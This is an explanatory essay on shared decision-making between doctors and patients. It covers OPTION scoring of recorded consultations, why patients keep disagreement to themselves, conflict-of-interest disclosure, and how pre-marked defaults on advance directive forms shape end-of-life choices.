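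In his own practice, Ubel combined advice with a question about values. He once admitted a man with emphysema who might need a ventilator if his lung infection got worse. When the man asked for advice, Ubel described the risks and asked the man what kind of patient he was. The man said he was willing to take a chance, "even if it's only 1 percent", and Ubel recommended keeping the ventilator as an option. Ubel wrote afterwards that he didn't know who had made the decision. The recommendation followed from what the man said, so his preference did affect the outcome. But few people like to describe themselves as someone who gives up, and asking how much time on a machine he would tolerate might have led to different advice.

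### When surgeons admit their bias

A surgeon can disclose some of the values behind their advice by admitting that surgeons tend to favor surgery. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel found that this admission makes patients more likely to choose surgery. University of Utah Health reports that in recordings of 219 veterans with prostate cancer, surgeons made such an admission to 35 men, and 25 of them (71%) had surgery. Of the 184 men who heard no admission, 47 (26%) had surgery. The two groups had been about equally interested in surgery before the visit.

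Much of that 45-point gap probably reflects the stronger recommendations that came with the admissions. In the experiment, 447 men without prostate cancer watched a video of an actor playing a surgeon who described surgery and radiation. Random assignment determined whether each man saw a version in which the surgeon admitted a bias. Of the men who heard the admission, 74% chose surgery, compared with 64% of those who didn't.

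Of the men who heard the surgeon's admission, 66% recognized that he was likely to be biased, compared with 40% of those who did not hear it. But the men who heard it also trusted him more and thought him more competent, apparently because he had been candid, and their higher opinion of him seems to have outweighed the warning.

Candor is some evidence of honesty, so trusting the surgeon more isn't foolish. But an honest adviser can still be biased. Most surgeons would choose surgery for themselves, just as many financial advisers invest their own money the way they advise clients to. A man who wants to correct for a surgeon's bias would probably do better to also see a radiation oncologist, who is likely to be biased in the other direction.

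## What observers find when they score recorded consultations

In the recordings of veterans with prostate cancer, urologists seldom asked how much sex mattered to the patient. To compare doctors across clinics and illnesses, researchers most often use a scoring system called OPTION, short for Observing Patient Involvement in Decision Making. Trained raters watch or listen to a recording, or read a transcript, and score how far the clinician involves the patient in a decision, from 0 to 100.

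### How the scoring works

The original version of Observer OPTION has 12 items, and a shorter one introduced in 2013 has five. Elwyn, Grande and Barr (2018), in *Observer OPTION 5 Manual*, tell raters to mark each of the five items from 0 to 4: 0 for no effort, 1 for minimal, 2 for moderate, 3 for skilled and 4 for exemplary. Raters add the marks and multiply the total by five, so the maximum score is 100. Two raters should score each recording independently. They first practice on five consultations and compare notes until their agreement is above 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

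Suppose the man with prostate cancer from the opening example sees a urologist, who asks for his thoughts. He says he would like the cancer gone but would hate to wear pads. The scores in this invented consultation are based on the sample phrases in the manual.

| What the clinician should do | What the urologist does | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that there are options, or that someone has to make a decision | Says "There are a couple of ways to treat this" | 1 |
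| Offer to help the patient understand the options and think them over | Nothing | 0 |
| Explain the options, or check that the patient understands them | Describes surgery, radiation and surveillance, with the benefits and harms of each and how likely they are, but doesn't check that the man has understood | 2 |
| Ask what the patient prefers | Asks "What did you think?" | 1 |
| Work the patient's preferences into the decision | Says "I think you're happy with surgery, so let's do that" | 1 |

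The urologist gets 5 marks out of 20, or a score of 25 out of 100. He gets one mark on the last item, for a very poor attempt, because surgery is the treatment most likely to leave the man needing incontinence pads. He would have earned a second mark by adding "Did I get that right?", and a third by first summing up the man's reasons.

The 12-item version assesses much the same behaviour with narrower items. It also scores clinicians on asking about the patient's fears and how much say the patient wants. On both versions, marking every item 1 gives a score of 25, and marking every item 2 gives 50.

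### Average scores

The first large review was *Assessments of the extent to which health-care providers involve patients* (2015), by Couët and colleagues, which covered 33 studies found in searches up to 2012. Where nobody had tried to increase patients' involvement, the mean score was 23 (standard deviation 14), slightly below the score for a minimal effort on every item. Scores were higher after programs to encourage shared decisions in eight of the nine studies of such programs, and higher in longer consultations in eight of the 15 studies of consultation length.

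General practitioners with no special training in sharing decisions also score low, even though they often know their patients well. Ubbink and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of general practitioners and found a median score of 16 in the 21 studies of doctors without such training. The scores ranged from 1.5 to 57.2, and all but one were below 30. General practitioners often deal with less serious problems than specialists do, and their consultations are short, at 13 minutes on average. Within general practice, though, longer consultations did not score higher.

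The largest analysis so far is a chapter of a thesis on kidney cancer, *Shared decision-making in renal cell carcinoma* (Bresser, 2026). It pooled 71 studies that used the 12-item version and 41 that used the five-item version.

| Mean score | 12 items | 5 items |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to increase involvement | 25.1 | 31.8 |
| In primary care | 20.7 | 20.3 |
| In specialist care | 27.3 | 34.0 |
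| After an attempt to increase involvement | 38.4 | 47.7 |

The five-item version tends to give higher scores, probably because it puts more weight on preferences and gives doctors credit for responding well when the patient raises the options. On that version, consultations that ran ten minutes longer scored about 4.5 points higher, even after Bresser adjusted for the setting and the type of decision. On the 12-item version, the association with time disappeared after a similar adjustment. More time may allow more discussion, but patients who ask a lot of questions also make consultations longer.

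There is little sign of progress. On the 12-item version, studies from before the 2015 review averaged 22.8 and later studies averaged 25.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These averages combine very different consultations. Over 99% of the variation between studies comes from real differences, such as who took part and how raters scored, rather than from chance. Comparisons between illnesses are especially unreliable. For example, consultations about respiratory conditions had one of the lowest average scores on the 12-item version (20.4) but the highest on the five-item version (65.6).

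Researchers haven't agreed on what score is good enough. Few people would want a full discussion of every option for a sore throat, so in *Shared decision-making performance of general practice residents*, Baghus, Giroldi and colleagues (2024) asked 20 Dutch trainees, after each of 98 consultations, how relevant shared decision-making had been. The average score was 22.3 when the trainee thought it was relevant and 12.7 when the trainee didn't. The trainees evidently made more effort when they saw a reason to, but even then the average score fell short of minimal shared decision-making.

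### How doctors word their advice

A score doesn't tell us what the doctor said. *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment* analyzed what 20 Dutch clinicians said to actors playing nearly identical 76-year-old patients. The standard treatment is chemotherapy and radiation followed by surgery, after which up to half of patients survive five years. The main alternative, a higher dose of radiation with chemotherapy and no surgery, spares patients some lasting problems with eating, but only about 15% survive that long.

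About half the surgeons openly advised surgery, often at the outset, and many also steered the patient in less obvious ways. All 20 described the surgical plan first and at some length. Most brought up the alternatives halfway through or later, often in fewer words, and one never mentioned any. One surgeon told the patient that the whole team had discussed his case, and then began, "Our treatment proposition is to start with radiotherapy combined with chemotherapy".

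The clinicians also described the treatments in terms that favored surgery. They called surgery "standard treatment" or "the gold standard" and the other treatments "second best" or even "hypothetical". Some told the patient he was "eligible" for the treatment they preferred. Being eligible is good news medically, but hearing it may leave a patient feeling lucky to qualify when he should be asking whether he wants the operation.

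A radiation oncologist in the same study began by saying that there were multiple treatment options and that they would look together at which was best. The patient then has to say which option he prefers, and he can choose any of them without contradicting the doctor. If a surgeon instead opens by proposing a plan, the patient can only accept it or object, and objecting means contradicting an expert who has just given an opinion. A doctor who lists options can still steer the patient through their order, their labels and the time spent on each.

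The large difference in survival makes a firm recommendation easy to defend. The actors' script also had them prefer surgery, so the advice matched what the patient wanted, but the clinicians who gave it at the outset didn't yet know that. None of the 20 discussed how much say the patient wanted.

Despite all this steering, the clinicians' average score was 40.1 on the 12-item version, well above the usual level. The researchers suggest that shared decision-making may have become more accepted, but Bresser's figures make that unlikely to be the main reason. The consultations were fairly long (34 minutes on average), and the clinicians knew that researchers were studying how they informed patients. They also earned marks for mentioning alternatives and explaining pros and cons, and lost none for calling one of the options "hypothetical". The range of scores, from 18 to 67, is more informative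 than the average. The clinicians all saw much the same patient, so how far a patient takes part seems to depend a lot on which doctor he sees.

### What the score leaves out

OPTION measures what the clinician does. The *OPTION Rater Manual* (Elwyn, Edwards and colleagues, 2005) explains that it was hard to design a scale that rated the clinician and the patient at once. It also argues that because the professional has more power, patients are unlikely to take part unless invited. It acknowledges that raters do not evaluate who takes "control" of the decision.

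The score therefore can't show whose preference prevailed. A man who has read about surveillance before his appointment and refuses surgery has decided for himself, even if his doctor made no effort to involve him and scored close to zero. Another doctor might score 80 even though her patients always choose what she recommends. The imaginary clinics Hill and River could have identical scores, even though patients ignored the doctors' advice at one and mostly followed it at the other.

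The score also works badly when patients delegate the decision. The five-item version has no item for asking how much say the patient wants. The 12-item version has one, but in *Clinicians' Involvement of Patients in Decision Making*, a comparison of public and private practice, every clinician scored 0 on it in every consultation. If a doctor does ask and the patient prefers to leave the decision to him, he may lose marks on other items for doing what she wants. Bresser answers that inviting patients to take part, informing them and asking for their views matter even when they want a more directive doctor. This is partly right, but a patient who knows she has a choice and hands it over may reasonably not want to go through the alternatives.

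A single recording may also miss much of the decision. The Dutch patients with pancreatic cancer had several days between two consultations to work out what they wanted, so a recording of the first would have missed most of their part in the decision. Elwyn and colleagues advise raters to score every visit in which a patient and clinician work on a decision and keep the highest score for each item. Suppose a surgeon gets 2, 1, 3, 0 and 0 on the five items at the first visit and 0, 1, 1, 3 and 3 at the second. The visits score 30 and 40 separately, but 60 when the highest item scores are combined. If the patient had seen a different member of the team each time, raters would average the two visits instead, giving 35.

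Raters don't always agree, particularly about single items. In the public and private practice study, their agreement was 0.79 for the total score but between 0 and 0.7 for individual items. In *Shared Decision‐Making and Body Mass Index in Australian Antenatal Care*, where the average score was only 9, two raters both gave one clinician 2 marks out of 48. They agreed on the first mark, but one gave the second for saying that there was more than one way to proceed, and the other gave it for explaining pros and cons. In the esophageal cancer study, the raters never agreed well enough to work separately, so both scored every consultation, then averaged or discussed the results.

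*Measuring shared decision making in oncology* (Bomhof-Roordink, 2022) reports a review of 40 other measures of shared decision-making. Of those tested for agreement between raters, 47% also did poorly. A difference of a few points between two doctors therefore means little, but disagreements between raters are too small to explain why average scores are so low.

### Why patients give higher ratings

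Patients usually rate their involvement in decisions much higher than observers do. Baghus and colleagues had the trainees and their patients fill in questionnaires right after each consultation. Patients rated nine statements, such as "My doctor and I selected a treatment option together", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Shared Decision-Making (SDM) for Female SUI* (Osse, Gontijo-Santos Lima and colleagues, 2025) used the same questionnaires with women in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands who had stress incontinence (leaking urine when coughing or exercising). In *Perceptions and observations of shared decision making during pediatric otolaryngology surgical consultations*, parents rated consultations about ear, nose and throat surgery for their children.

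| Ratings of the same consultations, out of 100 | Observers | Doctors | Patients or parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch trainee general practitioners (means) | 19 | 57 | 73 |
| Stress incontinence (observers' mean, others' medians) | 42 | 82 | 87 |
| Children's ear, nose and throat surgery (medians) | 29 | 80 | 85 |

Part of the gap comes from the scales. A patient who "more or less agrees" with all nine statements gives the doctor 60, while a doctor who makes a moderate effort on every OPTION item gets 50. So the numbers in the table don't prove that patients exaggerate.

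A fairer test is whether patients give higher ratings to the consultations that observers rate highly, and they do so only slightly. For the Dutch trainees, the correlation between observers' scores and patients' ratings was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between observers' and trainees' ratings was higher, at 0.51. In the incontinence study, when observers gave a consultation ten more points, patients gave it only 0.7 more, and the true figure could be zero. *Patients' and Observers' Perceptions of Involvement Differ* (Kasper, Heesen and colleagues, 2011) had already reported a similar mismatch.

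If nearly everyone gives a high rating, there is little variation for observers' scores to match. This may explain the incontinence result, since half of the women's ratings fell between 76 and 95. It explains the trainees' result less well, because their patients' ratings varied widely (standard deviation 27).

Baghus and colleagues suggest that patients may not have known that their preferences mattered, because the trainees hardly ever raised the subject. Patients have trouble noticing what a doctor has left out. A man who has never heard of surveillance may sincerely report that he and his urologist weighed the options, even if they discussed only surgery and radiation.

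Patients may also mean something different by involvement. According to research that Osse and colleagues cite, patients tend to feel involved if they can ask questions, express their views and reach an agreement with the doctor, even if they leave the decision to the doctor. They may also count what they learned from other staff or before the visit, which observers can't hear. The women with incontinence had already tried pelvic floor therapy without enough success, so many probably arrived expecting to discuss surgery. General goodwill may also have raised their involvement ratings, since the median satisfaction rating was 10 out of 10.

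Observers' ratings are better evidence of whether the doctor mentioned an alternative, but only the patient can report whether she felt free to choose it.

Observers' scores may still be related to who decided. Osse and colleagues also asked the women whether they, the doctor or both had made the decision. Observers' scores averaged 44 when the woman said she had decided herself, 39 when she said the decision was shared and 32 when she said the doctor had decided. Only nine women said the doctor had decided, so that average is very uncertain. Still, if OPTION purely measured sharing, the consultations that women described as shared should have scored highest. Doctors may score higher when they lay out the options and then leave the choice to the patient.

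### Scoring by language models

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can do the scoring. In *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making*, a model and a human rater applied the 12-item version to 61 training cases with simulated patients. They agreed well on total scores (0.86), although the model gave the higher score in 69% of cases. As with pairs of human raters, agreement was weaker on some items, and was as low as 0.52 on the item about asking how the patient would like to receive information. Because there was only one human rater, the comparison doesn't show whether the model differs from human raters more than they differ from each other.

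Real consultations are probably harder to score than training cases. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) uses recordings of real visits by children with complex medical needs to compare models that receive only instructions, models trained on visits that people have already scored, and a combination of the two. It also checks whether the same family appears in both the training and the test recordings, a common error that can make a model seem more accurate than it would be with new patients.

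Ponce-Ponte (2025), in *Developing an AI framework to automatically detect shared decision-making in patient-doctor conversations*, used 157 recorded visits about blood thinners. The models learned to predict whether one sentence follows another in a conversation, rather than to imitate raters. Ponce-Ponte used them to measure how well each reply fits what came before, then tested whether this measure was associated with OPTION scores. One worry is that "okay, doctor" fits well after almost any recommendation, so a conversation can flow smoothly because the patient isn't contributing much.

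A model that matched human raters perfectly would still score only the doctor's behavior, but it would make much larger studies affordable. Researchers could score thousands of consultations in one health system, record beforehand what each patient wanted, and see whether patients whose doctors score highly are more likely to get what they wanted when the doctor recommends something else.

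## Why patients keep disagreement to themselves

Observers can score only what patients and doctors say aloud, so they miss objections that patients keep to themselves. Suppose the man with prostate cancer is leaning toward surveillance when his urologist recommends surgery. He has to guess how the urologist will react if he says so. The urologist might explain or reconsider, but he might also take offense, and the patient may need his care for years. If the patient expects offense and sees little chance of changing the plan, he may sign the consent form, as he would if he agreed or had chosen to leave the decision to the urologist.

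### What patients are afraid of

In *Encounters with “Gods on Their High Thrones in Heaven”* (2011), Frosch, May and colleagues asked 48 primary care patients in six focus groups about voicing disagreement with their doctors. They published the full study in 2012. The patients came from practices in Palo Alto, California, and were 65 years old on average. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, each session began with a short video about several treatments for a heart problem, to show that one illness can have more than one reasonable treatment. The patients then discussed asking their doctors questions, stating preferences and disagreeing.

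The patients wanted to share decisions, but many thought that challenging a doctor could get them worse care later. One 64-year-old man, whom O'Reilly (2012) quotes in *Some patients fear speaking up will upset their doctors*, wondered whether a doctor who gave way to him might "resent it and therefore not quite be as good". Others worried that asking too many questions would give them a reputation as difficult patients that would stay in their medical records. Some looked up treatments at home and hid this from the doctor.

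These people should have found it easier than most to speak up. Nearly all had at least some college education, and about 40% had incomes of $100,000 or more. The researchers found it "difficult to imagine" that less well-off people would not share the same concerns, according to *Patients’ Fear of Being “Difficult” Could Hamper Shared Decision Making* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Focus groups are good for finding out what people worry about, but not how many people worry about it. One person's story can remind others of their own, and the researchers had put disagreement on the agenda. Some of the fears did come from experience. Participants described arguing with authoritarian doctors, often unsuccessfully.

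To measure how common the reluctance is, the same group surveyed 1,340 people over 40 who had seen a doctor in the past year (Adams, Elwyn and colleagues, *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions*, 2012). Asked to imagine choosing a treatment for heart disease, 93.1% said they would ask the doctor questions and 94.0% said they would discuss their preferences, but only 14.0% said they would voice disagreement if the doctor's recommendation conflicted with what they wanted.

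Most respondents thought they were capable of disagreeing (79.0%). Far fewer thought it was socially acceptable (14.0%) or would lead to a good result (15.2%). Among the people who would not disagree:

- 51.5% worried that it might get in the way of the care they wanted
- 47.2% feared that the doctor would see them as a difficult patient
- 40.0% thought it would damage the relationship

Nearly every patient is willing to state a preference, but few are willing to disagree with a doctor, even though the same words can do both. "I'd rather avoid surgery" is a preference if a patient says it before the urologist makes a recommendation, and an objection if he says it afterwards. A doctor who recommends first may therefore keep most patients from voicing preferences they would otherwise have shared.

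The 14% figure probably understates patients' willingness to disagree. Respondents answered on seven-point scales, and the researchers counted them as willing only if their answers averaged at least 5, so people in the middle of the scale counted as unwilling. The same cutoff applied to asking questions and discussing preferences, so it can't easily explain the gap between those and disagreement. Real patients also object more often than the survey would lead us to expect. When clinicians in Massachusetts recommended statins, about 22% of patients declined at first. Even if every patient in that study had privately disagreed with the recommendation, the share who said so would have been higher than 14%. However, declining a statin is probably easier than declining a surgeon's recommendation.

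### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Some patients lose confidence in their own view before they worry about the doctor's reaction. *Barriers and facilitators for shared decision making in older patients*, a review of studies of people with several chronic conditions, found that older patients doubted they could contribute anything meaningful. *Barriers and facilitators to shared decision-making in hospitals from policy to practice*, another review, found that some patients stay out of decisions because they fear making the wrong one, although the reviewers had low confidence in this finding.

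Upbringing matters too. A 42-year-old patient in *Shared decision-making in Cervical Cancer Care at Tikur Anbessa Specialized Hospital*, a study from Ethiopia, said that people there grow up thinking physicians know better than they do what is good for them. An oncologist at the same hospital described a woman who took offense when her doctor let her choose between chemotherapy and radiation, because she thought a competent doctor would have told her which was best. Reassuring a patient like her that disagreement is welcome would not do much, because she isn't hiding a preference.

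In other places, patients keep quiet because of how staff treat them. In *Shared decision-making between patients and healthcare providers at rural health facilities*, a study from eastern Uganda, one patient said some health workers are so rude and quarrelsome that "you fail to express your view freely to them". Relatives can feel the same pressure. In the review of older patients, family caregivers felt at the mercy of individual staff members.

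### Whether the fear is justified

Patients' fear of disagreeing with clinicians is justified only if disagreeing makes clinicians see them as difficult and therefore treat them worse.

There is reasonable evidence that clinicians find it harder to deal with patients who don't accept their advice. Clinicians in *Challenges to Compassion for Patients Considered ‘Difficult’ to Care for* described frustration with patients who resisted advice or held conflicting beliefs about health. In *Difficult Clinical Encounters in Chronic Wound Care*, Hackert, Weger and Stürmer (2026) interviewed 37 nurses, who said treatment was harder when patients didn't follow it. But these clinicians also complained about insults, aggression and lying, so we can't tell from their answers how they feel about a patient who disagrees politely.

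Well-informed patients can also annoy doctors. In *Which patient and surgeon characteristics are associated with surgeon experience of stress*, surgeons reported more frustration with patients who had consulted three specialists or searched the internet extensively before the visit. So if a man gets several opinions on his prostate cancer, the next surgeon he sees may like him less.

Whether a patient is labeled "difficult" depends partly on the doctor. *The Patient, the Physician, or the Relationship* notes that younger physicians, and those under stress or with weaker communication skills, seem more likely to report having difficult patients.

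The evidence for the second step comes mainly from two Dutch experiments. Schmidt, Van Gog and colleagues (2017), in *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis?*, gave 63 trainee family doctors six written cases, some with patients who behaved in distressing ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, diagnostic accuracy averaged 0.54 for difficult patients and 0.64 for neutral ones. Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues (2016), in *Why patients’ disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning*, repeated the comparison with 74 trainees in internal medicine and eight cases, each in versions that differed only in the patient's behavior. Accuracy averaged 0.41 for difficult patients and 0.51 for neutral ones.

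In the second experiment, the trainees recalled slightly fewer of a difficult patient's clinical findings (30% against 33%) and more of the behavior (26% against 18%), although they spent about as long on each case. Mamede and colleagues conclude that the behavior used up attention the trainees needed for the medical problem. If so, a doctor can give a difficult patient worse care without resenting or punishing her. In the first experiment, reconsidering a case improved the diagnosis by about as much as difficult behavior worsened it, and it helped with both kinds of patient.

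These trainees read about disruptive patients, not patients who said they would prefer a different drug. Experienced doctors might do better with a real patient, or the real patient might distract them more. Pachiou, Humm and colleagues, in *Association Between Patient Behavior and Clinician Emotional Burden, Perceived Performance, and Decision‐Making*, surveyed dentists who fit implants about encounters they had found challenging. Difficult behavior was associated with a greater emotional burden but not directly with worse performance, as rated by the dentists themselves. Dentists who felt more burdened were more likely to avoid similar patients.

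The worry about medical records also has some basis. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* examined notes on people with an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain. Negative words appeared in 15% of these notes, compared with 3% in a comparison group, and the most common was "refuse". A note that a patient refused treatment may be accurate, and doctors have good reasons to write it down, but the next doctor will read it. *Negative Patient Descriptors* cites an experiment by Goddu and colleagues in which people read invented chart notes. Openly stigmatizing language, which was harsher than "refuse", made their attitudes toward the patient more negative and led them to plan less aggressive treatment for pain.

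Estimates of how common stigmatizing language is depend heavily on what researchers count. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found it in 43% to 59% of notes, varying by type, a far higher share than in the sickle cell study.

### Teaching patients to speak up

Patients may be right to fear that their doctors will like them less if they are more assertive. *How to Speak to Your Psychiatrist* (2011) reports a small trial at a hospital in Munich. Researchers randomly assigned 61 inpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder to five hours of training in shared decision-making, including role-play, or five hours of mental exercises. Psychiatrists then rated the trained patients as more difficult than the others, and the trained patients trusted their doctors less.

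A larger trial didn't replicate this result. Hamann, Parchmann and colleagues gave similar training to patients in four German hospitals and analyzed results for 215 of them (*Training patients with schizophrenia to share decisions with their psychiatrists*, 2016).

| What psychiatrists reported | Trained patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared for consultations | 79% | 44% |
| Asked about alternative treatments | 71% | 56% |
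| Brought a relative | 41% | 24% |
| Objected to the doctor's recommendations | 54% | 53% |
| Average difficulty score | 43.0 | 44.0 |

Trained patients were more active in consultations, but their psychiatrists found them no more difficult than other patients, and they trusted their doctors about as much. So patients can probably ask about alternatives without much risk to the relationship. The trial can't show whether disagreeing is equally safe, because the training didn't increase disagreement. More than half of the patients in both groups objected at some point, again far more than 14%, but they had weeks on the ward in which to do so, and some were there involuntarily.

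None of these studies tracked whether patients who disagreed politely went on to get worse care. A man who calmly says he prefers surveillance probably risks little more than a few awkward minutes. The fear of worse care is more realistic for a patient who is angry or already has several refusals in her record.

When patients keep disagreement to themselves, doctors can miss medically relevant information. *Occurrence of sensitive topics during ward round* describes a chief physician who wanted to replace a patient's diazepam, a sedative, with the related drug lorazepam. The patient objected, saying they had experienced hallucinations and delirium after doctors gave them lorazepam during an earlier alcohol withdrawal. The withdrawal, rather than the drug, may have caused these symptoms, but the physician could consider the question only because the patient spoke up. Among patients who had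 sensitive topics to discuss, disagreements like this were associated with lower satisfaction, so speaking up may be unpleasant even when it is useful.

### When refusing looks like an accusation

Patients may also go along with advice because they don't want to hurt the doctor's feelings. If a doctor mentions that he will earn a fee when the patient takes his advice, a refusal can look like an accusation that the fee has biased him. Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain call the worry about seeming to make this accusation "insinuation anxiety". Their earlier paper, *The burden of disclosure* (2013), reported a related effect in six experiments. People who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, because they now knew that the adviser wanted something from them.

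The three researchers ran four more experiments to separate the two pressures. In one, 785 people listened to a recorded doctor recommend either an early colonoscopy or minor surgery at a distant center. Some heard the doctor admit that he would profit, while others read this on a sheet from the clinic's receptionist.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | No disclosure | Doctor discloses | Clinic discloses |
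|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the doctor | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Worry that refusing will suggest the doctor is biased | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Likelihood of following the advice | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

People's trust in the doctor was about equally low however they learned of his conflict of interest, but they were more willing to refuse when he hadn't told them himself. The difference was small, and average worry stayed below the midpoint of the scale. In this experiment, disclosure also made people less likely to follow the advice, which is roughly what regulators hope for.

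In one face-to-face experiment, people were more likely to follow a recommendation when the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest. On a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, a man in business clothes offered passengers $5 for completing a short survey, then let them swap the money for a lottery worth $4.72 on average. When he gave no advice, 8% chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he recommended it after admitting that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42% did, although passengers trusted him less.

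Insinuation anxiety can explain only part of this, because it was only slightly higher after the admission, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Some passengers may have wanted to help the man earn his bonus, a motive patients are less likely to have toward a surgeon. But the contrast with the recorded doctor is a reason to be careful with imagined choices, because people may underestimate how uncomfortable it is to refuse someone in person.

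Patients put more trust in surgeons who admitted that surgeons favor surgery, but less in doctors who admitted to a financial interest. Either admission can make advice harder to turn down. In an ordinary consultation, where nobody mentions a conflict of interest, insinuation anxiety (the fear that refusing advice will imply the doctor is biased) is probably a minor reason for silence compared with the fear of worse care.

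### Who has the most to lose

In the survey by Adams and colleagues, reluctance to disagree did not vary with age, race, education, income or health. The only predictor was the role people wanted, with those who preferred to make their own medical decisions twice as likely to say they would disagree. The lack of a difference by income partly supports the guess that less affluent patients share the fears of the Palo Alto groups. But the respondents were volunteers from an online panel, mostly white and nearly all insured, so the survey provides little evidence about people on the margins of the health system.

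The consequences of disagreeing may be uneven even if patients fear them equally. *Negative Patient Descriptors* found that Black patients at one American medical center had 2.54 times the odds of White patients of having a negative description in their notes, after adjustment for their health and social circumstances. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* also found more such language about Black patients, though the difference was smaller. A Black patient who expects an objection to count against her may therefore be right.

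Women may also be under more pressure. On the ferry, when the adviser admitted to a bonus, the share of women who took his advice rose from 15% to 47%, with no clear difference among men. The researchers had not predicted this result, and the adviser was always the same middle-aged man, so the experiment needs repeating. In the study of stress, surgeons reported more frustration with female patients.

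*Difficult Doctor–Patient Relationships and Attachment Style in Primary Care* found that doctors rated patients as more difficult if they were in worse health or had a fearful attachment style, meaning that they want help but find it hard to trust the person giving it. The patients with the most reason to stay on good terms with their doctors are therefore more likely to be seen as difficult even before they voice any disagreement.

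### Disagreement that comes out later

A clinician writing for GeriPal, a blog about geriatrics and palliative care, took a child to a doctor who prescribed antibiotics. The clinician disagreed but nodded, then left the prescription in the car's glove box for a year and a half. The clinician respected the doctor, but had no trouble disagreeing with equally respected colleagues at work.

The doctor's records would show this visit as a recommendation that the parent accepted. Frosch told O'Reilly that doctors should explicitly invite patients to disagree, because otherwise they "may end up with a treatment you’re not able to follow up with". He thought that many doctors, perhaps most, don't know that their patients are afraid to speak. Doctors may not find out afterwards either. In the small Munich trial, three patients said six months after leaving the hospital that they had stopped taking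 their medication, but their psychiatrists believed all three were taking it as prescribed.

No one knows how much untaken medicine reflects hidden disagreement. People also forget pills, can't afford them or stop because of unexpected side effects. Adams and colleagues suggest a link between reluctance to disagree and poor adherence, but they didn't measure it. In the larger German trial, 56% of trained patients and 60% of the others were following their treatment well a year later, so encouraging patients to take part didn't improve adherence. But the training didn't lead more of them to object, so it may not have reduced hidden disagreement.

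Patients who privately reject a drug can decide not to take it once they are home, though a doctor who thinks the drug has failed may then raise the dose or add another. A man who agreed to surgery when he would have preferred surveillance can cancel until the day of the operation, but he has to tell someone.

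## Default options in medical and end-of-life choices

A default option, which takes effect if a person makes no active choice, can work like an unspoken recommendation. People often leave a preselected box on a form unchanged, even though crossing it out offends nobody and the fear of seeming difficult should matter much less than when a patient has to tell a surgeon that they disagree.

Organ donation is the best-known example of a default in medical choices. Some countries sign people up as donors only if they ask, and others sign up everyone who doesn't object. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which sign-up rates were in the high nineties where people had to object and far lower where they had to ask. Countries also differ in other ways, so experiments are better evidence of the default's own effect.

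### Why people keep the default

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and each suggests its own test.

| Explanation | Why a person keeps the pre-marked option | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Changing it takes work | Make it easier or harder to change |
| Implied advice | She assumes that whoever wrote the form thinks it best | Vary who chose the default, and how far she trusts them |
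| Loss from the status quo | It already feels like hers, so she notices what she would give up by switching | Ask her to list her thoughts, and see whether she dwells on losses |
| No settled preference | She works out what she wants only when asked, starting from what is in front of her | Record preferences beforehand, and see whether people with firm ones move |

The last explanation is compatible with the others, because someone with no settled preference is easier to influence in any of these ways. People with firm preferences do override defaults. When the US government introduced drug coverage for older people, the default plan had a $250 annual deductible, and most enrollees chose a plan without one.

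Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare how effort, implied advice and a sense of the status quo contribute to the effects of defaults. Two trained coders read 58 sets of results and judged how far each design relied on each of the three. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw more implied advice or a stronger status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the experiments varied it much, whereas real policies do. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarized statement. The coders also had to guess what participants were thinking, and they agreed with each other only moderately about advice and effort.

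If implied advice is part of the explanation, a default should lose force when people distrust its author, and one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite found this. Patients mostly trust their doctors, so a form from the clinic may carry some of the doctor's authority. (Software that arrives with certain actions already approved may borrow its maker's authority in the same way.)

### Two trials with seriously ill patients

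In an advance directive, people state their wishes for future care in case they become too ill to decide, and they can appoint a surrogate to decide for them. One might expect people to have firm views about how they want to die, so advance directives are a hard test of whether defaults influence choices.

Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, recruited 132 outpatients at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital. All were at least 50 and had an incurable disease of the chest, such as lung cancer or severe lung scarring. None had an advance directive. The researchers randomly assigned each patient one of three forms, all valid under Pennsylvania law:

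- The comfort form came with an X beside the goal of relieving pain and suffering, and beside refusals of five treatments that might prolong life, such as a feeding tube.
- The life-extending form came with an X beside the goal of living longer, and beside acceptance of the same treatments.
- The standard form had the same options with nothing marked.

Patients who disagreed with a choice already marked with an X could cross it out and initial another option. The patients took the forms home, and the researchers encouraged them to involve their families and doctors.

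Ninety-five patients returned a completed directive, and the researchers analyzed 94. Comfort was the goal of 77% of patients given the comfort form, 61% of those given the standard form and 43% of those given the life-extending form. Refusals of specific treatments followed the same pattern. For example, 54%, 45% and 26% of the groups, in the same order, refused a feeding tube, and 42%, 32% and 20% refused attempts to restart the heart.

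The gap between the two pre-marked forms is 34 points. If no patient reacts against the pre-marked option, 43 of every 100 patients would choose comfort on either form, 23 would not choose it on either, and 34 would choose it only if it was pre-marked. This effect is well short of the 80 points at River, the imaginary clinic where the doctor's advice settled most cases, but it is still large for such a serious choice.

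An investigator then telephoned the patients and explained what a default was and how their form had differed from the others. The investigator read their choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of the 95 decided to reconsider. One returned a new form, changing only the person he had appointed to decide for him, and the other never sent one back. Two months later, satisfaction with the planning was above 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups.

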